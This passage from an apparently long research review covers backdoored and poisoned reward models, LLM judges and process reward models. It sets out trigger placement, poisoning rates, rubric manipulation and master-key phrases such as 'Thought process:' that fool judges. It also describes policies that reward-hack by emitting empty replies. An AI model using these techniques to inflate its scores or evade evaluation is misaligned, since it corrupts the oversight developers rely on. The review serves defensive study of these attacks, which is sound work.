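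A second repair kept the features unchanged and added a learned correction to each score. It restored 91.5% of the reversed preferences on the factual questions but only 21.3% on the Anthropic data. When the researchers fitted both repairs to a mixture of reworded, annotated and triggered pairs, suppressing features restored 78.0% of the reversed preferences on the Anthropic data, and the learned correction restored 17.1%.

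Neither repair would be safe to leave on if the trigger is rare. Suppressing the features also introduced errors in 4.4% of the Anthropic judgements that had been correct without the trigger. If a developer scores 1,000 pairs that the model would normally rank correctly, and one contains the trigger, the repair would probably fix that one and cause errors in about 44 others. Applying the repair only to pairs that the classifier flags would help, but if the classifier's 7.3% error rate applies to ordinary pairs, it would wrongly flag about 73 pairs for each one that contains the trigger.

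The experiments also leave open what the 200 features represent. Every reversed pair contained "SUDO" and no normal pair did, so the features might respond to that word, to any capitalised word at the end of a prompt, or to the reversal itself. The researchers did not try a second trigger string, so it is unknown whether the features would also respond to strings similar to "SUDO". They did test their classifier on new kinds of rewording and annotation, but with an unpoisoned reward model. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model did the rewording, and from 93.9% to 83.1% with new annotations.

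### A test for false activation

A test of false activation in a reward model needs a clean model for comparison, because any added text may change some rankings. For a string s, let the reversal rate be the share of test pairs whose order changes when a tester adds s to the prompt. Then

false activation of s = reversal rate in the poisoned model − reversal rate in the clean model.

A useful test for the trigger "SUDO" would include near misses such as "SUDA", "SUDOKU" and the lower-case "sudo", a real command that gives a user administrator rights and that programmers often type. It would also include fragments such as "SU" and "UDO", and ordinary rare words such as surnames, product codes and abbreviations in capitals. The exact trigger should also be tested in the middle of the prompt and in an answer, since the poisoned comparisons always had it at the end of the prompt.

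The tester should record changes in the harmless answer's lead as well as reversals, because reversals alone would miss weaker reactions. Suppose harmless answers normally lead by 2 points and the full trigger lowers that lead by 4. A near miss that activates the trigger feature at 40% strength lowers it by 1.6. The harmless answer still leads by 0.4, so the ranking is unchanged, but the lead has shrunk by four fifths. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so it would favor the harmless answer much less strongly.

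No published study seems to have run this test on a backdoored reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained models with seven different trigger strings but tested each model only with its own. Testing each model with the other six as well would have given 42 measurements of how a backdoor responds to odd text the attacker did not plant.

Clean accuracy only loosely limits how often the trigger feature could be firing by mistake. Rando and Tramèr's 7B model with 10% poisoning had a clean accuracy of 74.1%, slightly above the unpoisoned model's. If ordinary text completely reversed the model's preferences on 2% of prompts, accuracy would fall by about one point, which is no more than the test's typical sampling error.

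Measuring rarer false activations takes more prompts. If none of 2,300 ordinary prompts set off the backdoor, the true rate could be as high as about 0.13%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 ordinary prompts with no false activations.

The models for such a test are public. Rando and Tramèr released the poisoned reward model, and the competition's organisers released a clean one trained from the same base model on the same harmlessness dataset. Trying 100 strings on 2,300 pairs would require no training, only scoring 460,000 answers with each model.

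## Backdoors in judges and in models that score reasoning steps

Most of the evidence on triggers comes from reward models that give a whole answer a single score. Developers also use judges, which write out their verdicts, and process reward models, which score each step of reasoning. Researchers have planted backdoors in judges, and under the strongest attacks the judges gave poor answers almost perfect scores. Nobody seems to have published a backdoor in a process reward model, but how step scores are combined shows where a trigger would have the most effect.

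### What a judge reads and writes

A judge is an ordinary language model that writes its score as text, without the small scoring layer of a conventional reward model. The judge in Tong and colleagues' main experiments reads an instruction, a response, a reference answer that deserves full marks, and a rubric describing what each score from 1 to 5 requires. It then writes a paragraph of feedback followed by a score.

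In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) define a judge more generally, as a function of the items it evaluates and a context. Given one item, it scores it; given two, it can pick a winner; and given more, it can rank them. The context may include instructions, criteria, worked examples and earlier conversation. Any of these inputs can carry a trigger, and they often come from different sources. For example, the policy writes the response, a user writes the instruction and a developer writes the rubric.

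Tong and colleagues trained their judge by supervised fine-tuning, so it learned to predict each word of the feedback and then the mark. For the mark, the loss is

loss = −log p(mark | instruction, response, reference answer, rubric, feedback).

This depends on the mark itself, so a trigger anywhere in the input can make "5" more likely without the cancellation that occurs under the Bradley–Terry loss.

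A judge's backdoor is also harder to locate. In a conventional reward model, a researcher can trace the trigger's effect to the one layer that produces the score. A judge's mark depends partly on the feedback it has just written, so a trigger could make the judge write praise, which leads to a high mark, or it could leave the criticism in place and change only the mark. Tong and colleagues' poisoned training examples keep the criticism. In the ones they print, about 80 words of feedback still fault the response for lacking depth, but the mark has been changed to 5.

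A 70-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to look for this contradiction flagged clean cases more often (78%) than cases with a trigger (at most 66%). The worked examples in its prompt reverse the meanings of "yes" and "no" given in the instructions, so a corrected prompt might do better.

### Three levels of access

Tong and colleagues (ICLR 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as a judge on 100,000 graded responses, 10% of which they poisoned. They also trained a Llama model to put the trigger in everything it wrote, and had it answer 80 test prompts. They counted the attack as successful when the judge gave an answer the top score.

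They compared three attackers. The weakest publishes web pages that a dataset may later collect, and so controls the text but not the marks. A dishonest annotator controls both, but not which items end up poisoned. The strongest attacker supplies the finished judge and can also choose the items. These are the results when the trigger was a rare word:

| Access | Attacker controls | Mean mark, clean judge | Mean mark, poisoned judge | Attack success rate |
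|--|--|--|--|--|
| Minimal | Text | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Partial | Text and marks | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Full | Text, marks and choice of items | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

The answers were poor. GPT-4o-mini, the reference judge, gave those in the last row an average of 1.61. The weakest attack raised the mean score by a full mark, so its success rate alone understates its effect.

"Full access" describes the scenario better than the experiment, because Tong and colleagues did not edit any weights. They chose items that did not already have the top mark, so that only the trigger could explain the new mark. Someone who supplied the weights could use any poisoning rate and keep retraining until the backdoor worked. The attack exactly as they tested it could be carried out by an employee who could edit the dataset.

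The backdoor also worked in other judges. With full access and 10% poisoning, the success rate was 90% in a Qwen model and 79% in a Llama model of similar size.

### One per cent, and an uneven record

Tong and colleagues report that with full access and 1% poisoning, or about 1,000 items, the judge gave the top mark 81.2% of the time and the mean mark rose from 1.4 to 4.6. But they give the success rate as 76.4% in their introduction and 76.3% in the detailed results in an appendix, which cover five poisoning rates. Clean accuracy in this experiment was 45% before poisoning.

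| Poisoning rate | Mean mark | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1% | 4.54 | 76.3% | 22.5% |
| 2% | 4.25 | 67.5% | 23.8% |
| 5% | 4.93 | 95.0% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 4.43 | 95.0% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 4.95 | 97.5% | 27.5% |

The mean mark at 10% cannot be right. If 95% of the answers received a 5 and the rest received at least a 1, the mean would be at least 4.8. The discrepancy in clean accuracy at 1% matters more. Tong and colleagues describe a fall of about 5 points and call the attack stealthy, but in the table the judge's agreement with the reference halves. Both versions support the finding that 1% is enough to inflate the marks, but a developer would be more likely to notice the drop shown in the table.

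The annotator's 25% success rate also looks odd beside the 1% result. The training data contained about equal numbers of each mark, so about a fifth of randomly chosen items already had a 5. An annotator who poisoned 10,000 random items would therefore have falsified about 8,000 marks, eight times as many as the attacker with full access needed for a success rate of 76% or more.

Luck may explain much of this, because success rates in *Pick Your Poison* varied widely with the choice of poisoned examples. Tong and colleagues say they averaged their main results over three random seeds, but every percentage in the main table is a multiple of 1.25, as a single run on 80 prompts would produce. The 25% figure is therefore weak evidence that a dishonest annotator could do little harm.

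### A poor yardstick for stealth

In the main experiments, clean accuracy, here the share of exact matches with GPT-4o-mini's marks, was only 42.5% before poisoning. It was measured on 80 answers, so chance alone produces a typical error of 5.5 points. In one setting, clean accuracy rose by 12.5 points after poisoning, which is more likely noise than an improvement.

Tong and colleagues report an average fall in clean accuracy of 2.6 points, but the 18 results in their main table average to a fall of 5.5 points. In nine of the 18 settings, the attacker wanted the judge to give a rival's model the lowest mark. Clean accuracy fell in all nine, by almost 10 points on average, which is too consistent to be chance. A developer with a few hundred test items would probably detect a fall that large, but one who already accepts a judge that disagrees with the reference more than half the time may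 not be looking closely.

An attacker needed less access to lower a rival's scores than to raise those of their own model. With control of the text alone, a biblical writing style raised the rival's share of lowest marks from 63% to 83%, and an unusual sentence structure raised it from 61% to 84%. The same two triggers had earned the attacker's own model no top marks under minimal access. The rare word backfired, reducing the rival's share of lowest marks from 69% to 45%.

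### Triggers in the instruction and the rubric

Tong and colleagues also moved the rare word to other parts of the judge's input, still with full access and 10% poisoning:

| Position of the trigger | Mean mark before | Mean mark after | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy after |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Response | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% | 45.0% |
| Rubric | 1.48 | 4.44 | 67.5% | 43.8% |
| Instruction | 1.46 | 3.81 | 60.0% | 38.8% |

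The difference between the rubric and the instruction could be chance, but the response was clearly the most effective position.

High marks would be less useful to an attacker in the other two positions, because every response to the same instruction would get the bonus. A competitor on a leaderboard, for example, would gain no advantage. A saboteur could still benefit, because if every response received a 5, the judge would no longer separate good responses from bad ones on those prompts. The bonus also matters when scores are compared with a fixed threshold, such as when a developer keeps only the training answers that a judge marks 4 or higher.

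### Judges that choose, filter and rank

A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses. Tong and colleagues trained one and compared the attacker's model with Google's Gemma 9B. These are the results for the rare word:

| Access | Attacker's model wins, clean judge | Attacker's model wins, poisoned judge | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Minimal | 18.8% | 31.2% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
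| Partial | 27.5% | 25.0% | 78.8% | 43.8% |
| Full | 22.5% | 95.0% | 78.8% | 53.8% |

On clean inputs, the judge with the working backdoor agreed with the reference barely more than half the time, about as often as a coin toss would, though Tong and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight. With partial access, the attack ruined the judge without planting a backdoor. Triggers based on style and sentence structure failed at every level of access, and the attacker's model won less often than before.

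In a separate test of poisoning rates, poisoning 1% of the data was enough for the attacker's model to win 98.8% of the time. Tong and colleagues calculate from this that an attacker would need to corrupt only 900 of the 90,000 human votes collected by the website Chatbot Arena. They did not train a judge on those votes, and the site ranks models by the votes themselves, so the calculation applies only to a judge that someone later trains on them.

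The attack on the safety classifier, which labels prompts as safe or unsafe, is a better example of stealth. After 10% poisoning, a Llama classifier with about a billion parameters labelled 82.9% of unsafe prompts containing the trigger as safe (the paper's abstract gives 89%), while its clean accuracy stayed at 92.7%. The attack's success rate was already 45% before poisoning. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) made a newer and larger safety classifier miss up to 96% of harmful prompts with 1% poisoning, without changing any labels.

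The backdoored document reranker put marked passages first in almost every search. Its ordinary performance slipped a little, with a standard measure of how high the relevant document appears falling from 0.226 to 0.205. Tong and colleagues attacked four kinds of judge, and the backdoors were best hidden in the two that output a label or an order without writing feedback. The judges were also trained on different tasks and data, so the lack of feedback may not be the reason.

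Tong and colleagues' triggers looked much the same in training and in testing. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, includes triggers that are less directly related to the training data. In one case, the poisoned training prompts refer to Joe Biden by various titles but never by that name, which is the trigger in testing, so a developer who searched the training data for the trigger would find nothing.

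### Changing the rubric instead of the judge

An attacker who can edit the rubric may not need a backdoor. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) rewrote a judge's rubric without changing its weights or inputs. They wanted the judge to perform as well as before on the benchmark a developer would check, but worse on another set of prompts.

The researchers used a language model to revise the rubric over many rounds. For the benchmark, they showed the model the judge's real mistakes and asked it to improve the rubric. For the target prompts, they showed it correct verdicts labeled as mistakes, so each revision moved the judge further from human preferences on those prompts. They discarded any rubric that lowered performance on a held-out part of the benchmark.

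In the most extreme case, a rubric lowered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge's agreement with human labels on harmlessness from 82.6% to 54.7% on the target prompts, while raising it from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark. The same rubric lowered agreement on the target prompts by about 22 points in a Gemma judge and 19 points in a DeepSeek judge, although Ding and colleagues had not tuned it for either. Checking the rubric against a second benchmark did not reduce the damage in this case, though it roughly halved the much smaller damage in one test of helpfulness. The shift also carried over to policies trained on the judge's verdicts.

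The subject of the prompt triggers this attack, rather than a secret string. Anyone can read the rubric, but that may not help much, because people who compared the original and altered rubrics without knowing which was which tended to prefer the altered ones. The attack is most relevant to systems such as DeepSeek's, where the reward model follows written rubrics. Developers need to control changes to the rubric as they would control changes to training data.

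### Labels for reasoning steps

Given a problem and a solution, a process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct. The nearest published attack, in *Backdoors in RLVR*, plants a backdoor in a policy during training on automatically checked tasks. It works through the policy's training data and does not alter the checker, which is a fixed rule.

Poisoning a process reward model would in some ways resemble poisoning a judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training usually applies the loss only at the end of each step. If the model gives a step probability p of being correct, the loss is −log p when the label is "correct" and −log(1 − p) when it is "wrong". Because each step has its own target, a bonus shared by all the steps does not cancel, so a trigger in the problem could raise every step's score.

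One false label might also have a larger effect here than in ordinary preference data. Many datasets record only the position of the first wrong step, because it is unclear what would count as correct after that, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out. Suppose a ten-step solution contains a trigger and goes wrong at step 2. If an attacker labels it as free of errors, steps 2 through 10 all count as correct when none of them should.

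The source of the labels limits who could do this. A human annotator could lie about a step. In Monte Carlo estimation, a common automatic method, a program completes the solution many times from each step and labels the step with how often the completions reach the right final answer. Someone who only contributes problems or solutions cannot set those labels, much like the web publisher in Tong and colleagues' experiments, who controlled the text but not the marks and had little success.

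Automatic labels still contain many accidental errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects one common type, in which a wrong step gets too much credit because the solution later repairs the mistake. It also lets the model revise labels that contradict its own confident predictions during training. The method raised F1, a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms, by up to 27 points over training on the noisy labels. Deliberate poison might survive the same treatment, because once a model has learned the trigger, its confident predictions agree with the false labels.

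### Product, minimum, last step or average

To choose between whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number. The table shows four ways of combining the scores of a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and what happens when a trigger raises one of those scores to 0.99.

| Step raised | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step | Average |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
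| None | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.633 |
| First | 0.99, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.158 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.663 |
| Second | 0.9, 0.99, 0.8 | 0.713 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.897 |
| Third | 0.9, 0.2, 0.99 | 0.178 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.697 |

If the developer uses the product or the minimum of the step scores, the attacker has to raise the bad step's score. Raising it increases the product almost fivefold, while raising the first step's score leaves the minimum at 0.2. If the developer uses only the last score, the attacker can ignore the bad step and put the trigger at the end.

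Adding steps works best when a solution's score is the average of its step scores. Seven extra steps that each score 0.99 would raise the average from 0.633 to 0.883, while the product would fall slightly and the minimum would stay the same. Policies can learn to exploit this without a trigger. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the average step score made up 40% of the reward in one training run, and the policy wrote more and more steps as its reward climbed.

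The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the product or the minimum suits scores that estimate whether each step is correct. Models trained on Monte Carlo labels instead estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. For these models, the last score already takes the whole solution into account, and using it performed best.

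Developers combine step scores in different ways. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for models that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for models that output other kinds of scores. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the average did slightly better than the minimum, but used the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. An attacker who poisons public data would not know which rule a developer will apply, so they could not be sure which step to target.

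### One trigger in view of every later step

The steps are not independent, although the table treats them that way. A process reward model scores each step with the problem and all the earlier steps as context. A trigger in the first step is therefore still in the context when the model scores the second and third, and a trigger in the problem is in the context for every step.

Suppose the trigger adds 2 to the log-odds of every step, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the step's score. Scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.985, 0.649 and 0.967. Their product rises from 0.144 to 0.618 and their minimum from 0.2 to 0.649. This raises the product nearly as much as a trigger that lifts only the bad step, to 0.99, and the attacker no longer has to know where the mistake is or how the developer combines the scores. Whether a real model would extend a trigger's effect to later steps depends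 on its training data, and nobody has measured it.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on unpoisoned process reward models in *Reward Under Attack*. They searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. For the Skywork models, which use the last step's score, they put the string after the solution. For a Qwen model that uses the lowest step score, they put it between the problem and the solution, because text after the first wrong step could not change that step's score.

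The search worked well on the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model. On eight solutions not used in the search, the average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92. It rose only from 0.32 to 0.38 on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, and fell from 0.29 to 0.25 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Tiwari and colleagues credit the minimum for the Qwen model's resistance, since a string that raised one step's score tended to lower another's. But the larger Skywork model resisted almost as well without using the minimum. The Qwen result may also reflect a failed search, because the string lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44 even on the solutions used to find it. An attacker who poisons the training data would not depend on such a search, since the false labels could teach the model to raise the score of every step after the trigger.

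A trigger might also be easier to plant in the solution steps than in the problem. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the problem and left only the solution, the average score fell by just 0.07 in the Qwen model and 0.20 in the larger Skywork model, so both models evidently score a solution largely on its own text. Poisoned labels could, however, teach a model to give more weight to the problem.

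Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step does not protect against nearly empty solutions. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on the Qwen model's scores, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contained no mathematical error, so no bad step lowered the minimum.

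## Phrases that fool judges without any poisoning

Tiwari and colleagues' policy earned full reward for one empty sentence, though no attacker had planted a trigger. Zhao and colleagues ran into the same kind of failure in a judge and then measured it systematically. Their results allow a comparison between planted triggers and phrases that work without being planted.

### A training run that stopped answering

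Zhao and colleagues were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge was given the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and output "YES" if it judged that the two answers matched and "NO" if it didn't. The policy received a reward of 1 for "YES" and 0 for "NO".

During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It replied to 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and to another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the replies as correct.

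### Ten empty responses

To measure how common the problem was, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten responses that contain no answer: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the equivalents of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the whole response to every question in five benchmarks. The judge always had the reference answer and, under the standard prompt, had to output "NO" if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every "YES" was a false positive.

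The table gives the false-positive rates for "Thought process:". GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic, MATH contains harder school competition problems, and AIME is harder still.

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0% | 76.1% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 1.5% |
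| o1 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 34.0% | 10.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 23.8% | 34.4% |

Claude 4's rate of 0.5% on the multi-subject questions did not hold on MATH, where it accepted a blank space 58% of the time. The rate also depended heavily on the phrase. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 54% of the questions but a comma for 0.3%. Over all ten responses and five benchmarks, the average rate was 81% for LLaMA3-70B, 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, 15% for GPT-4o, 12% for Claude 4 and 6% for o1.

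In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) gave eight open judges a definite wrong answer with no special phrase, and the judges accepted it at most 2% of the time. A response that gives no answer fools a judge far more often than one that gives the wrong answer.

### Size, written reasoning and the missing question

Larger judges were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest false-positive rate, but its verdicts were nearly useless because its agreement with GPT-4o was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had both low false-positive rates and high agreement with GPT-4o, at 0.85 and 0.92.

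Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this. As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 88% to 0% on GSM8K, from 79% to 3% on MATH and from 54% to 0% on AIME. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62% to 50%. They recommend leaving out the question for mathematics, but caution that a judge of open-ended answers often needs it to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

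They also asked four judges to reason in writing before deciding, and took the majority verdict of five attempts. These are the average rates on the three mathematics benchmarks, with direct verdicts and with reasoning and voting:

| Judge | GSM8K, direct | MATH, direct | AIME, direct | GSM8K, reasoning | MATH, reasoning | AIME, reasoning |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
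| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |

Reasoning and voting helped in some cases and did great harm in others, most of all to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge on easy arithmetic. With reasoning, every judge was fooled most on the easiest problems and least on the hardest. This fits the idea that judges solve the problem themselves and accept an empty response whenever their own solution matches the reference. It doesn't explain the direct verdicts of the two LLaMA judges, which were fooled just as often on AIME as on grade-school arithmetic.

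Other work supports the same explanation for some judges. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answer for a different one and found that judges tended to follow their own knowledge when it conflicted with the new reference. When the new reference agreed with the judge's own knowledge, accuracy hardly changed. The paper did not test master keys.

### Twenty thousand truncated answers

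Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem by changing a judge's training data. The existing data had 160,000 items, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it "NO". A typical example is a sentence stating only that one needs to find the mode, median and average. They checked that none of the ten test phrases was among these sentences.

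They trained two judges on the combined 180,000 items. The average false-positive rate was 0.1% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 0.8% for the 32-billion-parameter one, and the worst rates for any phrase on any benchmark were 2.9% and 5.4%. Punctuation also stopped fooling the judges, although the added examples were all sentences. The smaller judge's agreement with human verdicts was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a judge trained only on the original 160,000 items, so the added examples had little effect on ordinary judging.

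When trained without the truncated answers, that comparison judge had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained Qwen model it was built on, although the two used different prompts. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from ordinary training in judging. The truncated answers mainly removed the remaining weak spots, such as an 11.5% rate for a blank space on NaturalReasoning.

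### New phrases against the repaired judge

Li and colleagues searched for new phrases automatically. A judge that outputs only "YES" or "NO" chooses between them by comparing two numbers, so its verdict depends on the sign of

F = score for "NO" − score for "YES".

The search gives a language model a question and builds strings of up to seven tokens from the model's most likely next tokens for a solution. It keeps the strings that make F negative. Because the strings come from a language model's predictions, a policy could plausibly write them during training.

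Li and colleagues then measured how often at least one string in the resulting pool fooled each judge. The rate exceeded 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four benchmarks. The single string "Okay," submitted as the whole response, fooled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge between 50% and 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The published 7-billion-parameter repaired judge held up much better, as did its counterpart without the truncated answers:

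| Benchmark | Without truncated answers | Repaired judge |
|--|--|--|
| AIME | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| MATH | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| GSM8K | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| Multi-subject | 2.5% | 2.3% |

These rates look worse than they are, because one success among hundreds of strings counts against the judge. If 800 strings acted independently, each would need to work only about once in 8,000 tries to produce a rate near 10%. When Li and colleagues appended the strings to a wrong answer instead of using them alone, neither judge accepted any of the responses. But the two columns are nearly the same, so the 20,000 truncated answers gave little extra protection against new kinds of phrases. Li and colleagues found the strings on other models, and a search aimed at the repaired judge might find strings that fool it more often.

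Li and colleagues describe Zhao and colleagues' repair as training on ten hand-picked phrases, but Zhao and colleagues used those phrases only for testing. For their own repair, Li and colleagues trained judges on the strings their search had found, together with ordinary wrong answers. The share of questions on which at least one unseen string fooled the Qwen3 judge then fell from 98% to 0.4%. It rose to 10% when they repeated the search on other models and tested only the new strings.

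*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, points out that Zhao and colleagues tested their repair only on fixed responses, without training a policy on the repaired judge. Li and colleagues did train policies, using a very small Qwen model and 500 MATH problems. They called a run collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers among 8,000. Five of ten runs collapsed with the original Qwen3 judge, and none did with the repaired one. Across MATH and GSM8K, most of the original judge's false positives were empty answers.

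A judge can pass the test with fixed strings and still fail in training. Another verifier that Li and colleagues tried accepted the new strings less than 4% of the time, yet all five policies trained on it collapsed. When a response broke off before the answer, this verifier supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then approved it.

### Judges in 2026

The rates from 2025 do not describe current judges, because newer models have replaced all the proprietary ones that Zhao and colleagues tested. No one seems to have published a test of the ten phrases on the leading judges of late 2026, so the available evidence comes from related tests.

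In the most direct of these, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026, *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*) tried short master-key attacks on five judges that decide whether a simulated cyberattack succeeded. The phrases worked poorly, changing at most 20% of a judge's verdicts and none for three of the judges. The task is quite different from comparing an answer with a reference, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

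Some reward models accept responses that contain no answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested a generative reward model on 250 responses that never reached a final answer. The model accepted 11.5% of them when a fixed program verified part of the judgement, and 15.1% without the program. The study also lists "self-answering", in which the judge supplies the answer itself, as a failure to test for.

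Recent judges make few mistakes on ordinary responses, but they differ in whether those mistakes are mostly too lenient or too strict. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports no errors for GPT-5.5 with a basic prompt, 8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 13 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, out of about 250 verdicts each. All of the Gemini model's errors were too lenient, compared with one of Claude Sonnet 5's. Among the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of errors came from accepting a wrong answer. A lenient judge is presumably easier to fool with an empty response.

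The newest models also remain sensitive to superficial changes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on pairs of answers and found that adding a book reference, a quotation or a web address changed between 27% and 35% of their verdicts. This is no reason to expect high rates for master keys, however, because a lone colon doesn't look like evidence the way a citation does.

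### Planted and unplanted triggers compared

| | Planted backdoor | Master key |
|--|--|--|
| Origin | An attacker's training examples | Ordinary training |
| Secrecy | Only the attacker knows the trigger | Anyone can look up known phrases |
| Specificity | Works on the poisoned model, sometimes with variants | Many phrases, on many unrelated models |
| Who can find it | Mainly the attacker | Researchers, users and policies in training |
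| Could clean data have prevented it? | Only if the data contained the trigger | Largely, yes |

A developer can check where a suspicious phrase came from by testing it on unrelated models. If it works on many of them, it is probably an accident rather than a planted trigger. Rando and Tramèr's trigger had no effect on a reward model trained on clean data. Master keys, however, fool judges from several companies, and strings that Li and colleagues found on general-purpose models fooled a specialised judge, Omni-Judge, on almost every mathematics question. The check would mislead a developer if an attacker had chosen an existing master key as the trigger, or had poisoned data that many companies use.

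Variants of a phrase can differ widely in effect, whether the phrase was planted by poisoning or fools the judge without it. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones similar to their phrases. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." for 50% of GSM8K questions, nearly as often as the original. But it accepted "mental process" for only 1% of the multi-subject questions, compared with 29% for "Thought process:". Fu and colleagues' paraphrases of a planted question also differed severalfold in effect.

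A search that finds master keys would probably miss a secret trigger. Li and colleagues' method considers only strings that a model is fairly likely to write, so it would exclude a made-up word such as "chuela2502" at the first step. Poisoning a judge doesn't necessarily make such a word more likely, because the judge learns to predict verdicts, not the responses it reads. A policy in training is limited in the same way, since it rarely writes unlikely strings. Training the judge on truncated answers would not prevent a planted backdoor, because none of those answers contains the trigger.

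### The same symptom from different causes

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes both planted and accidental failures to features that happened to predict the preferred answer in training. Master keys look like planted triggers, but most of the evidence on how they work suggests a different cause.

In *BadJudge*, the judge gave top marks to nearly all of the complete but poor responses that came with the planted trigger. Master keys are much less effective when they accompany a wrong answer instead of replacing the response. At least one of Li and colleagues' strings fooled the Qwen3 judge on every question when it replaced the response, but on only 23% when it followed a wrong answer. For a Qwen2.5 judge, the rate fell from 79–100%, depending on the benchmark, to 3.5%. When the response contained an answer, these judges usually compared it with the reference.

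A blank space also fools these judges, and it is unlikely to have predicted good answers in training. It seems more likely that the judges accept a response by default when it contains nothing to check. Training specifically for judging reduced that tendency, whereas training on poisoned examples creates a backdoor.

Another way to separate the two is to remove the question, which almost eliminated false positives on mathematics for Qwen2.5-72B. A judge that had learned to reward a planted word in the response should keep rewarding it without the question, because the word would still be there. Deleting the question from a backdoored judge's prompt would test this.

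Some accidental triggers behave more like planted ones. Omni-Judge accepted 58% of wrong answers when Li and colleagues could append any string from their pool. Many of the strings that worked on this judge imitated the hidden markers that separate turns in a chat, which have a special role in a language model's training. When the string was the whole response, excluding every string that contained such a marker or a word like "answer" cut Omni-Judge's acceptance rate from 30% to 1.4%. The same filter lowered the Qwen3 judge's rate only from 98% to 94.5%.

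## Whether retraining, weight averaging and ensembles remove the backdoor

Zhao and colleagues could repair their judge because they knew what kind of text to label as wrong. A developer who suspects a planted trigger usually doesn't know what it is, which rules out some repairs. For example, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* suppressed the features that a trigger activates, but this required examples containing the trigger. Retraining on clean data, averaging weights and combining several models' scores don't require knowing the trigger.

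### Retraining on clean data

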